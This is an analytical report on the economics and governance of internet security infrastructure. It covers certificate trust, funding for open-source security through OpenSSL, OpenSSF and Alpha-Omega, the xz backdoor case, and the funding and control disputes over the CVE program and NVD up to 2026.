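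In 2024 the European Union tried to limit browser makers' discretion by adopting a regulation that requires them to recognize website certificates from issuers that European governments have approved. In November 2023 more than 500 security researchers and other experts had warned that an earlier draft could force browsers to trust an issuer even after it had proved unsafe. The final text allows browser makers to take precautions when they have well-founded concerns about a security breach. This meets the most serious objection, but a government could still dispute whether a concern is well founded.

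Browser makers also face some pressure from their own users, who may switch if one browser blocks sites that the others open. This pressure protects large certificate issuers better than small ones, which helps to explain why DigiNotar lost trust in days while Symantec kept some of it for more than a year after Google proposed withdrawing it.

### Goodwill, reciprocity and enforcement

| | Automated Indicator Sharing | Cyber Threat Alliance | CA/Browser Forum |
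|---|---|---|---|
| What participants owe | Nothing | A minimum score each week | Compliance with the common rules |
| Who can check | CISA, which can count submissions | The alliance, through its scoring software | Anyone, through public logs |
| Penalty for falling short | None | Loss of the other members' data | Loss of browsers' trust |
| Who takes part | Government agencies and many kinds of company | Security companies | Certificate issuers and browser makers |

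Participants did more when they stood to lose something by holding back, as one would expect from Gordon and colleagues' model. But the comparison is weak evidence that incentives caused the difference. Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing halved between 2020 and 2021 although its rules had not changed, so something other than incentives contributed to the drop. A well-staffed voluntary program with better data might have kept more of its members. The Cyber Threat Alliance attracted companies that were already good at collecting threat data, and they might have shared a good deal without a quota.

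Certificate issuers also have an easier duty than companies asked to share threat data, such as banks. Issuers must do their own work properly, but they do not have to give competitors anything valuable. Their output is public, and a browser can test much of it against a written rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether a bank has kept quiet about a break-in, and no company controls access to the bank's customers the way browser makers control access to an issuer's.

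The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require security firms, cloud providers or other critical companies to share threat data. A 2022 law already requires some operators of vital systems to report serious incidents. Fines would serve the same purpose as the browser makers' penalty, but regulators would still have nothing like the public certificate logs. A reluctant company could comply by sending CISA large numbers of useless indicators.

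## Paying for open-source security, 2014 to early 2026

Browser makers can impose security requirements on certificate issuers, but nobody can do the same to volunteers who give their code away, because the volunteers owe their users nothing. Companies that want such code to be safer must do the work themselves or pay someone else to do it. In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library revealed how few companies had done either.

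### What OpenSSL lived on

Netcraft, an internet research firm, counted about half a million websites with trusted certificates that were open to Heartbleed. Banks, governments and makers of network equipment also relied on OpenSSL. The foundation that raised money for the library usually received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to an essay by its "money guy", Steve Marquess, which Zeus News republished. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL without a full-time job elsewhere. An article in ACM Queue estimated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year, for a library of more than half a million lines of code.

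The foundation also sold its developers' time at $250 an hour. Most customers paid for a feature or a government certification they needed. Hardly any paid to have old code reviewed, because every other user, including their competitors, would have benefited equally. Marquess thought the certification work had arguably made the code worse and taken time away from improving it.

Publicity about Heartbleed brought in roughly 200 donations in a week, mostly of $5 or $10, totaling about $9,000. A year of donations at that pace would have paid for slightly less than one full-time developer at the foundation's consulting rate. Marquess wanted at least six, and thought the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for them. The foundation was also short of developers. It already had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody had time to work on, because very few people knew the code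 well enough and most of them had other jobs.

### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

On April 24, 2014, 17 days after the public learned of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects for its member companies, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, each backer pledged $100,000 a year for three years, and the companies' representatives would choose which projects to support. By the end of May the fund stood at $5.4 million, according to InternetNews (*Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*, 2014). At this rate, that equals three years of pledges from 18 companies.

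Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon could have paid these trivial sums at any time, but before Heartbleed nobody was watching who contributed. The crisis briefly turned many anonymous users into a small group of well-known companies that noticed one another's contributions, the kind of group in which Olson expected cooperation to be possible.

The first grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code, according to the Linux Foundation (2014). Others went to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, and to the Network Time Protocol project, which keeps computers' clocks in agreement. Three years later, the initiative's Nicko van Someren said in Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited* that OpenSSL's developers felt they were no longer responding to emergencies and could work on new features. The initiative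 had also listed more than 170 projects that might be at risk. It offered a badge to projects that met a checklist of good practices, and more than 60 of the 600 that signed up had earned one.

The initiative's worst investment was in software that synchronizes computer clocks. It funded both the original NTP project and NTPsec, a rival version started by developers who had fallen out with the original team. This left two understaffed projects instead of one, and the initiative renewed neither grant for 2017.

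Van Someren said at the time that there was more work to do than money to pay for it. The original three-year pledges were running out, and the backers had no obligation to renew them. A company that stopped paying would still get the safer code. The initiative continued until 2020, when the Linux Foundation merged it into a new body.

### OpenSSF and its members

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) began in August 2020. It combined the initiative with a coalition led by GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where many developers store and share their code (Linux Foundation, *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security*, 2020). The initiative had relied largely on grants, a weakness OpenSSF's founders tried to fix by funding the new foundation through membership dues, with extra contributions for particular projects (Vumetric, *Linux Foundation rolls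 bunch of overlapping groups into one*, 2020). In October 2021 OpenSSF announced $10 million in new funding from its members.

Dues also buy influence. Each premier member, the top tier, appoints a director. OpenSSF's *Minutes of Governing Board* (2022) and the 2023 minutes list the directors at each meeting. In July 2023, premier members held 22 of the 28 seats. General members, who pay less, shared three, and the other three went to a nonprofit, the technical council and an individual from the security community. Microsoft and IBM were also represented through their subsidiaries, GitHub and Red Hat. OpenSSF's rules allow only premier members to vote in the board's committees.

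The risk at OpenSSF is that the companies paying for the work will choose what is convenient for them. Vendor capture is usually a concern in bodies that judge their members' products, which is not OpenSSF's purpose. Several of its directors came from banks, which mostly use open-source code rather than sell it.

### The $150 million plan

In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a free tool that business programs use to keep records of their activity, and an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. A few volunteers maintained Log4j, which was part of a very large number of programs. The White House met with companies the next month, and at a second meeting in May 2022 OpenSSF presented a "mobilization plan".

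The Linux Foundation (2022) summarized the plan's ten parts, which included training for developers, a public risk rating for the 10,000 most important components, yearly audits of up to 200 of them, and an emergency team to help projects respond to flaws. The plan would cost $147.9 million over two years, according to VentureBeat's *How much will it cost to secure open source software*. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged a combined total of over $30 million.

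| | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plan | $147.9 million | Two years from 2022 |
| Initial pledges | Over $30 million | May 2022 |
| Raised for Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF's grant program | $7.5 million | 2022 |
| Alpha-Omega's grants | About $5 million | 2022 and 2023 together |

The grants came to about 3 percent of the plan's cost. That figure understates what companies contributed, because it leaves out OpenSSF's staff, its training courses and the engineers whom members lent to projects. The pledges covered services, infrastructure and personnel as well as cash. In TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023), Brian Behlendorf, who ran OpenSSF, said the companies had not handed over money on the day of the pledges. He said their message was "Come up with things and prove them out." He described the $150 million as a statement of what was possible,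 like an entrepreneur's first business plan. Aeva Black, who later led CISA's open-source program, told Cybersecurity Dive that the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised".

The minutes show that OpenSSF was also failing to spend money it already had. In December 2022 directors agreed that it could run a deficit in 2023 because it had a surplus to draw on. They then failed to approve the budget, with one director opposed and three abstaining. In March 2023 staff set up a meeting on how to spend money on the plan faster, but in July the general manager still described the plan as work without funding. Members had paid their dues, but they had not agreed which projects deserved large sums, and OpenSSF had too few staff to develop proposals.

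The companies were also losing interest. Black told Cybersecurity Dive that several companies moved developers from open-source security to AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, Black's former employer, did not dispute this but said it remained deeply involved, and Google said it was still investing substantially. By December 2023 some premier members had left OpenSSF or moved to a cheaper tier, though according to the minutes they had been inactive for some time.

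Companies were more willing to spend money they controlled on securing open-source software than to put it in a common fund. In an informal 2022 poll, OpenSSF's members and other stakeholders said they were already spending over $110 million and employing nearly 100 people full time on open-source security.

### How Scorecard, SLSA and Sigstore work

OpenSSF put most of its effort into tools. One of them, Scorecard, inspects a project's public code and history and rates it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices. It then averages the ratings, giving more weight to practices whose absence is more dangerous. If one volunteer maintains the picture code from the earlier example, five of the 18 checks might come out as follows.

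| Check | What Scorecard looks for | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous workflow | Automated build steps that an outsider could hijack | 10 | 10 |
| Code review | Approval of each change by a second person | 7.5 | 0 |
| Maintained | Activity in the past 90 days | 7.5 | 3 |
| Fuzzing | Automatic tests that feed the program malformed input | 5 | 0 |
| License | A published license | 2.5 | 10 |

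The weighted average is 147.5 ÷ 32.5, or 4.5. Setting up fuzzing would raise it to 6.1 and would probably expose the missing size check. A second reviewer would add another 2.3 points, but the volunteer would have to find one.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence of how a piece of software was built. This evidence, called provenance, is a record of the source code and build system used to produce the finished file. Google designed SLSA, and it reached version 1.0 in 2023.

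| Build level | What the user gets | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service creates and signs | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates each build and protects its signing keys | Most tampering during the build |

With such a record, the maker of the hospital system can automatically check that its copy of the picture code came from the maintainer's public files through the expected service. The record doesn't show whether the code is good.

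Signing lets a user check who published a file. Traditionally, a developer had to guard a secret key for years, and anyone who stole it could sign malicious files in the developer's name. Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived key.

1. The maintainer's computer creates a temporary pair of keys, one secret and one public.
2. The maintainer logs in to an existing account, such as one at GitHub or Google. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account for ten minutes.
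3. The computer signs the release and throws the secret key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, much like the logs for web certificates.
5. A user's software checks that the signature matches the file, that the certificate names the expected account, and that the log entry dates from those ten minutes.

An attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can still sign files, but the maintainer can find the false signatures in the log. Developers can use the same method to sign the tools that AI agents load.

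### Do the tools help?

By the end of 2024, 62,618 projects on GitHub were using Sigstore, and its log held 144 million signatures made since its general release, according to OpenSSF (2024). Scorecard's automated version had about 7,600 installations. The signature count is a weak measure of adoption, since automated systems may sign every build of a program. The project count is small compared with the hundreds of millions of public repositories on GitHub, though most of those matter to almost nobody. A better measure would be the share of widely used packages that have adopted the tools.

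*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan, Harris and colleagues, 2023) tested whether packages with higher Scorecard scores have fewer reported flaws. It covered packages from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported flaws. The models accounted for only 9 to 12 percent of the variation in the number of flaws, so the scores explained little of it.

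Popular projects tend to be better run, and they also attract more people looking for flaws. A project with clear instructions for reporting a flaw will probably receive more reports. The result therefore doesn't show that good practices cause flaws. Zahan and colleagues also suspected that the flaw data were too sparse. On this evidence, Scorecard is a reasonable checklist, but its total score, like the CVSS base score, has no proven link to safety.

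The evidence on package signing is more useful to a funder. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu, Chigges and colleagues, 2024) compared Maven Central (for Java code), PyPI (for Python code), Docker Hub (for packaged applications) and Hugging Face (for AI models). Maven Central requires signatures, and nearly all of its packages had them, while hardly any packages in the other three did. News of attacks and new industry standards had little effect on how many people signed. Dedicated tools made signatures more likely to be valid, and people who started signing usually continued.

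Sigstore can therefore improve the quality of signatures, but registries decide whether most developers sign their packages at all. Like browser makers, registries can set conditions that developers must meet to reach users. This supports the decision by several OpenSSF members to pay for security work at the registries. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, has said the aim is for every project in a registry to inherit strong practices.

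### Alpha-Omega's grants

Alpha-Omega began in early 2022 with money from Microsoft and Google, and Amazon's cloud business joined them. Its "Alpha" side pays for security staff at large open-source organizations, such as the Python Software Foundation and the Eclipse Foundation. Its "Omega" side was meant to scan the 10,000 most important projects for flaws. In 2023 Alpha-Omega made 10 grants to 8 organizations, worth almost $3 million in total, and it credited its quick decisions to having few funders (Alpha-Omega, 2024). This small group contrasts with OpenSSF's 28-seat board and fits Olson's view that small groups find it easier to act.

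The Linux Foundation (2026) reported that Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants totaling over $20 million by March 2026. That averages a little under $300,000 per grant. In 2023 Behlendorf hoped that communities would see the value of their security teams and eventually pay for them, but four years after the first grants the original companies were still paying.

According to OpenSSF (2026), Alpha-Omega spent $5.8 million on 14 projects in 2025 and completed over 60 audits and similar engagements. OpenSSF, which had 117 member organizations by then, awarded $660,000 to its own technical projects and counted 52 flaws fixed through its security reviews. This work repaired important code, but the figures come from the organization that spent the money, and the number of fixed flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain.

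In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. AI tools were finding flaws much faster than maintainers could deal with them, and were producing worthless reports as well. Black described the developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, as "underwater" from sorting bad AI-written submissions. All the donors develop or sell AI tools, so companies adding to the maintainers' work were paying part of the cost, as Anderson's reasoning would recommend, but they chose the amount themselves. A co-founder of Alpha-Omega hoped to bring AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects", and $12.5 million spread over 200,000 projects would be about $60 each. Most maintainers can therefore expect the fund to provide software rather than wages. Greg Kroah-Hartman,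 a senior Linux developer, said in the announcement that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Freund traced the delay to xz Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in it that would have let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected machines.

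Jia Tan had started contributing to xz in 2021. The following year, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan soon began helping to run the project and publish its releases. The two versions with the backdoor came out in February and March 2024. They reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, two popular versions of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

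| Tool | What it could have done about xz |
|---|---|
| Scorecard | Very little. The project looked active, and it shared its lack of independent review with thousands of honest projects |
| Signing, including Sigstore | Nothing. Jia Tan was entitled to publish releases, and the signatures were genuine |
| SLSA | Something. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public code, so a build service working only from the public code would have left it out |
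| Fuzzing | Little. Google's free testing service covered xz, but in 2023 Jia Tan had it switch off a feature that the backdoor later used |

Under SLSA, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in public view, which would have made discovery more likely but not certain. The rest of the backdoor was already public, disguised as damaged test files. None of the tools addressed the main weakness, that one tired volunteer had nobody trustworthy to share the work with. Companies that depended on xz could have paid Collin or lent an engineer to review changes. A patient impostor can also join a funded project, but a second experienced reviewer would have made Jia Tan's task harder and helped Collin resist the pressure.

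These tools are worth having even though they would not have stopped the xz attack, because they help against stolen logins, which are much more common than two-year deceptions. In September 2025, attackers used a fake email to trick the maintainer of chalk and debug, two npm packages with enormous numbers of downloads, into giving away login details. They then published malicious versions. If npm had accepted releases of those packages only from an approved build service, the stolen login alone would probably not have been enough to publish them.

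### Tools or maintainers' time?

Some maintainers complain that companies would rather fund tools and standards that suit them than pay the people who write the code for their time. OpenSSF's minutes partly support this complaint. In November 2022 the board discussed four visions of its future. IBM's director argued for training ten million developers, Google's for a set of secure development tools, and Microsoft's for an emergency response center. Tracy Ragan of DeployHub, a much smaller company, argued for a "Funder of First Resort". The board made the tools its main focus and training its second priority. It decided to handle funding and emergency response "in a more opportunistic manner".

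Google had created Scorecard and SLSA and helped to create Sigstore, so the board chose a direction that Google had already taken. The choice also suits any large company that uses thousands of free components and wants machine-readable evidence about each one. The maintainers have to produce that evidence, and they gain less from it.

This is weak evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The tools are free to everyone, the technical council was already working on them, and representatives of smaller members and the security community took part in the discussion. Nothing in the public minutes suggests Google pushed the board away from its stated purpose. A simpler explanation is that the people who would have received the money had few votes.

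In the TechTarget interview, Behlendorf replied that most open-source developers already write code because their jobs require it. In his view, a foundation should instead pay for security services that nobody's job requires, such as audits and better processes, because those are in short supply. This argument is persuasive for big projects with many corporate contributors, but it fits small ones badly. In a 2024 Tidelift survey of about 400 maintainers, 60 percent said they were not paid for the work. Tidelift sold a service that paid maintainers, so it had an interest in the answer, but OpenSSL and xz both fit the description.

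GitHub's own fund comes closer to paying maintainers. Each project in its latest round receives $10,000, cloud credits and three weeks of security training. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports that the first 138 projects issued 191 new CVE entries and found and dealt with over 600 leaked passwords and keys. That is a good return on about $1.4 million in cash, assuming each project received $10,000. But $10,000 is a few weeks' pay for an experienced programmer, so it will not keep anyone working on a project for years.

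Germany has gone further with public money. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, began in October 2022 and had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects by late 2024, more than Alpha-Omega's corporate backers granted in four years. The agency pays for maintenance, including work on Log4j, and has begun paying some maintainers directly. Unlike an industry consortium, it doesn't have to show members a benefit to their own products. But it depends on the German budget, and most of its contracts still specify what the developers must deliver, so it too would have had to notice that xz needed help before it could provide any.

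Government money can also disappear. The Biden administration promised $11 million for open-source security in August 2024, and Black said a year later that the government was not following through. Cybersecurity Dive reported that cuts and departures at CISA had by then nearly ended its open-source work, though the agency said it remained focused on the subject.

The European Union is trying liability, the remedy that Varian proposed for weak links. Behlendorf opposed an early draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act because it would have placed expensive duties on people who only publish free code. The final law spares most volunteers and puts the main duties on companies that sell products. From December 2027 those companies must check the open-source parts they use and report any flaws they find to the maintainers. The maker of the hospital system will then have to deal with the picture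 code's flaws whether or not anyone else contributes, and paying the code's maintainer may be the cheapest way to do it.

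## Who controls and pays for the CVE list, 2016 to early 2026

Companies that must check the open-source code in their products for known flaws mostly rely on the CVE list. Vendors and researchers around the world write most of its records at their own expense, but the MITRE office that coordinates them depends on one customer, the US Department of Homeland Security, which now pays through its agency CISA. The list has nearly broken down twice, in 2016 because the office could not keep up with requests and in 2025 because its contract almost ran out.

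### The backlog of 2016

By March 2016 many researchers had been unable to get CVE identifiers for about six months. Kurt Seifried, a security specialist at Red Hat and a member of the CVE program's board, raised the problem with the other members. *Regarding the Distributed Weakness Filing system* (Seifried, 2016) lists the reasons researchers had heard: that MITRE did not cover the product, that it did not cover web applications, or that the vendor had declined to fix the flaw. The last reason is the hardest to defend, because users most need a warning when no fix is coming.

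The trade publication CSO counted 6,356 flaws without CVE identifiers among the 14,914 that became public in 2015, or about 43 percent. *Closing the CVE gap*, an account of the dispute by Black Duck, a seller of security tools, repeats that figure and also mentions estimates nearer 35 percent. It quotes a MITRE spokesperson's reply that databases with different definitions of a flaw will reach different totals. MITRE's own changes to its counting rules had shown this, but differing definitions do not explain why researchers who reported flaws in widely used products got no answer.

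Black Duck's *For want of a CVE* (2016) reports that researchers at a security conference that May blamed the delays on a change of leadership at MITRE in 2015 and a new system for sorting reports by email. Lack of money was probably a bigger cause. Defense Daily reported figures from a congressional inquiry showing that the program's funding fell from $6.7 million in 2012 to $1.7 million in 2015, then rose to $4 million in 2016. The worst delays began in 2015, when funding was lowest.

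Art Manion of CERT/CC argued in *Concerns about CVE coverage shrinking* (2016) that MITRE caused the delay by tying together two jobs, giving a flaw a number and analyzing it. Issuing a number for the flaw in the picture code takes seconds, but working out which versions lack the size check and whether somebody has already reported the flaw may take days.

Seifried and several other researchers acted on the same idea. *Distributed Weakness Filing (DWF) System* (Seifried, 2016) announced a rival scheme in which many organizations could issue numbers for their own flaws or other people's. Anyone else could ask one of them for a number, or apply directly through GitHub or by email. A flaw that already had a CVE identifier kept its digits, so CVE-2000-1234 became DWF-2000-1234, which made the scheme easy to adopt. The scheme was possible only because a CVE entry contained so little that a newcomer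 could copy the whole system in a few weeks.

MITRE made its rival, the Distributed Weakness Filing project, a CVE numbering authority. By December 2016 the project was one of 41 such authorities listed in the CVE Program's *2016 News & Events (Archive)* (2016).

### What Congress found

The House Energy and Commerce Committee first asked about the delays in a letter on March 31, 2017. MITRE did not tell the CVE board about the letter. In a May email, *On the topic of MITRE/Board transparency*, Williams (2017) asked why MITRE hadn't, and why it had apparently let the committee's April deadline pass without replying.

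The committee reported its findings in August 2018. The government had awarded or modified the program's contract 30 times in seven years, or about once every 12 weeks, according to CyberScoop's *House panel rips CVE contracting and oversight policies*. The committee's leaders thought this had pushed the program to focus on short-term problems, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers Want the Cyber Vulnerabilities Register Improved* (2018) reported. They had also asked for any internal analysis of what had gone wrong, and received nothing that examined the causes in depth.

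The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Letters to DHS and MITRE Corporation Regarding CVE Program Recommendations* identified two root causes of the program's problems, "the contract-based nature of the program and the lack of oversight". The committee recommended a dedicated line in DHS's annual budget and a review every two years. These recommendations were not law, and in 2025 the program was still running on a contract with an expiry date.

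### Sharing out the numbering

MITRE's main remedy for the backlog was to recruit many more numbering authorities.

| Date | Numbering authorities |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | 41 |
| 2024 | More than 400 |
| April 2025 | 453 |
| September 2025 | About 470 |

The April 2025 figure comes from *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, by CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, and the September figure comes from The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*.

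The remedy took some years to work. Open Source Security's *It's time to fix CVE* (2021) complained that the number of new identifiers had been flat for years and that companies such as GitHub and Snyk were inventing their own because getting a CVE number often wasn't worth the trouble. It warned that CVE might become an inconsequential niche. But in 2025 the program expected to add more than 45,000 records, over twice as many as in 2020.

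Most CVE records cost the US government nothing to write. The list gained nearly 23,500 records in the six months to September 2025, and The Record found that US taxpayers had paid for about 2,264 of them, a little under 10 percent. About 300 other organizations wrote the rest. The list is a sum of efforts in Varian's sense, and his model predicts that one firm would do all the work. Hundreds of firms contribute instead because each wants to describe the flaws in its own products itself.

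### Do vendors leave out their own flaws?

That incentive has a drawback. A company that finds a flaw through its own tests decides whether the flaw appears on the public list. Buyers sometimes compare products by counting their CVE entries, so a company that records everything can look careless beside a rival that records little. CISA has also said that software firms must choose between warning their customers and protecting their reputations.

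MITRE refused the CVE numbers in 2016, when it had too little money and was looking for ways to cut its workload. Its rule let a vendor keep a flaw off the list by declining to fix it, but nothing in Seifried's account suggests that vendors had asked for the rule.

Cloud services are a more serious case. MITRE had generally excluded flaws in online services since 2002 because customers had nothing to fix, though customers might still want to know that strangers could have read their files. As companies moved their records to the cloud, the exclusion kept more and more flaws off the list, which benefited the providers. Microsoft and Google began assigning identifiers to critical cloud flaws in 2024, even when customers had nothing to install. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025) was still planning a conference panel on these "no-action CVEs". The current rules have dropped the blanket exclusion,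 but CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 that the list still leaves out some kinds of flaw, including many in web applications.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, capture requires that the industry caused the rule to move away from the public interest. MITRE adopted the exclusion before the large cloud companies existed, and the rule later moved toward more disclosure. So the providers probably did not capture the program, though they had little reason to hurry the change.

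The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, have caused the opposite problem. They became a numbering authority in February 2024 and adopted a policy of assigning an identifier to any bug fix that might affect security. They reasoned that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and that nobody can reliably tell which ones are at the time of the fix. The number of kernel identifiers rose from a few hundred a year to thousands. This moved the work of sorting them from the people who know the code to the people who run it. The hospital's two technicians now receive alerts about drivers for hardware the hospital has never owned. The policy also assigns identifiers automatically only once a fix exists, which leaves users uninformed until then, as Seifried had complained.

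Vendors can reply that outsiders get things wrong. In August 2023 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, found that someone had obtained a CVE identifier for an old curl bug and that NVD had scored it 9.8, so administrators saw a critical flaw. The bug was an arithmetic error that could make curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. The project had fixed it in 2019 without considering it a security matter, and an engineer who knew curl would have dismissed the report in minutes. Stenberg asked MITRE to withdraw the entry, but MITRE kept it and marked it as disputed. In January 2024 curl became a numbering authority itself, partly to keep this from happening again.

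There is no available count of how often vendors misuse their position. The estimates of missing identifiers from 2015 combine flaws that MITRE refused with flaws that nobody had requested an identifier for. Disputes would be a better measure, but nobody seems to have tracked them closely, since the CVE Board had to ask a working group at one meeting to list the open ones. Even a complete list would omit flaws that vendors found themselves and kept secret. The cases show a conflict of interest and some bad results, but little evidence that vendors bent the rules to get those results.

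A researcher whom a vendor turns away can appeal to a supervising Root or apply to an authority of last resort. MITRE runs one of these, and according to its *Contacting the CVE Program*, people who find vulnerabilities can use its request form, as can product makers. The last-resort route matters most for products whose makers have never joined the program. The final appeal, however, goes to MITRE, whose refusals caused the crisis of 2016. In May 2025 the CVE Board (2025) was also asking MITRE to clarify and document how the last-resort process worked, and it later asked for a public plan to fix the problems with that process.

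### NVD falls behind

Scanners depend on the product lists that NVD adds to CVE records. In February 2024 NVD's staff abruptly stopped adding these and other details to most new records. Funding had dried up, according to CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* (2025). NIST, which runs NVD, cited the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies.

The security company VulnCheck found that NVD had not analyzed 11,885 (93 percent) of the 12,720 flaws it received between February 12 and late May 2024. NIST hired a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September, but VulnCheck counted more than 18,000 records still waiting that month. By spring 2025, NVD was back to its old pace, but the backlog kept growing because submissions had risen 32 percent in 2024, according to NIST.

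If NVD has not yet listed the products a vulnerability affects, a hospital's scanner raises no alert for it. A technician who sees a clean report cannot tell whether nothing is wrong or nobody at NVD has looked at the vulnerability yet.

Others filled part of the gap. In May 2024 CISA started Vulnrichment, which adds missing details directly to CVE records. VulnCheck became its largest private contributor and also published its own version of NVD's data. The CVE program pressed numbering authorities to supply scores and product lists themselves, which was sensible because a vendor knows which of its versions contain a flaw. But government analysts had checked how vendors rated their own products, and with fewer analysts at work, administrators are more likely to see only the vendor's rating.

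### The contract that almost ran out

On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum wrote to the CVE board that the contract to run the program would expire the next day. The letter leaked within hours. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but no new flaws would be added to it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 15 | Barsoum's warning becomes public |
| April 15, evening | CISA extends the contract by 11 months but does not yet announce it |
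| April 16, morning | Several board members announce a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the program |
| April 16, some hours later | CISA announces the extension |

If CISA is right that it signed the extension the evening before the Foundation was announced, the announcement could not have influenced that decision, although the order of events reported in Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) could suggest that it did. The public alarm may still have influenced CISA.

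According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* (2025), MITRE's contract with CISA was worth $57.8 million and had an option that ran to March 16, 2026. It also covered related work, such as a catalog of common types of programming mistakes. CVE's annual cost is unclear, as some sources told CyberScoop it was $60 million and others said about $25 million.

Hartman said there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". But MITRE's statement had thanked the government for finding "incremental funding", and CISA was undergoing deep cuts to its budget and staff. People close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its money had previously been in doubt until the last minute, which fits what the House committee had found seven years earlier. Even if CISA's explanation is right, the list is still vulnerable, because a late signature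 can stop it just as a budget cut can. Behlendorf, the former head of OpenSSF, wrote on Openwall's mailing list that the program had "Dodged a bullet for now". Behlendorf (2025), in *CVE program averts swift end*, expected it to be a long time before anyone could take US funding for granted.

After a lapse, flaws could still have been named for a while, because numbering authorities already held unused numbers and VulnCheck reserved further blocks as a precaution. But central publication would have stopped, and the public list would have fallen further behind the identifiers that vendors could still put in their notices. Over several months, two organizations might well have given the same flaw different names, as happened in 1998.

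Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* reported that the board members behind the Foundation had been planning it for about a year. They argued that a resource the whole world relied on should not depend on one government. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement by a coalition of technology companies called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, praised the program but also pointed to its reliance on American money and oversight.

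### CISA's claim to lead and the contract nobody could see

In late May, the CVE Board drew up a list of questions about funding and governance to send to CISA, according to its minutes (CVE Board, 2025). Members told The Record that by September they had received no answer about the contract's terms, what work it paid for or who checked that MITRE had done it.

That month, Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, responded in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that the role of leading the program belonged to CISA, and warned that private control would bring conflicts of interest and "industry capture". In a separate plan, CISA promised "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship", free public data, wider participation and a search for other sources of funding. A year later, it followed this with a framework for the quality of records (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines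 improvement plan for CVE program*).

Several board members, speaking anonymously, rejected the claim, arguing that the US government was one of 470 contributors and had never set the program's strategy. This fairly describes who writes the records but understates the influence of an agency that pays for everything else, as the events of April had just shown.

On January 21, 2026, the board learned that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond then. A member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and MITRE, the program's secretariat, again said it was unable to provide it (CVE Board minutes, 2026).

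CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that people close to the program understood that CVE had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the Foundation, said CVE had previously competed with other projects for leftover money. If this account is right, CISA had done roughly what the House committee recommended in 2018, but more than seven years later and after a funding crisis.

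The contract stayed secret. One person close to the program called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". MITRE cited legal protections, and a Freedom of Information Act request for the contract had gone unanswered. MITRE has no competitor for this work, so the usual reason for hiding a supplier's prices doesn't apply, and CISA could black out the sensitive parts. The total value of the previous contract was public. Without seeing the new contract, board members can't tell whether MITRE is failing to deliver a promised improvement or CISA never paid for it.

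The secrecy matters more because the board only advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to work at CISA, wrote for runZero (2026) that he was "desperate" for the authority to order better data and an updated website and see it happen.

### Government money, a foundation or several lists

One argument for government funding is that the US government has paid for over 25 years for a list that anyone can use for free, and no other funder has yet offered to do the same. The users of CVE are what Olson called a privileged group, in which one member benefits enough to pay for the shared good alone, so the list depends on the US government's budget. CISA's argument that industry funding would create conflicts of interest also has some merit, since companies would be paying for a record of flaws in their own products. But the argument applies equally to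 the present system, because those companies already write most of the entries.

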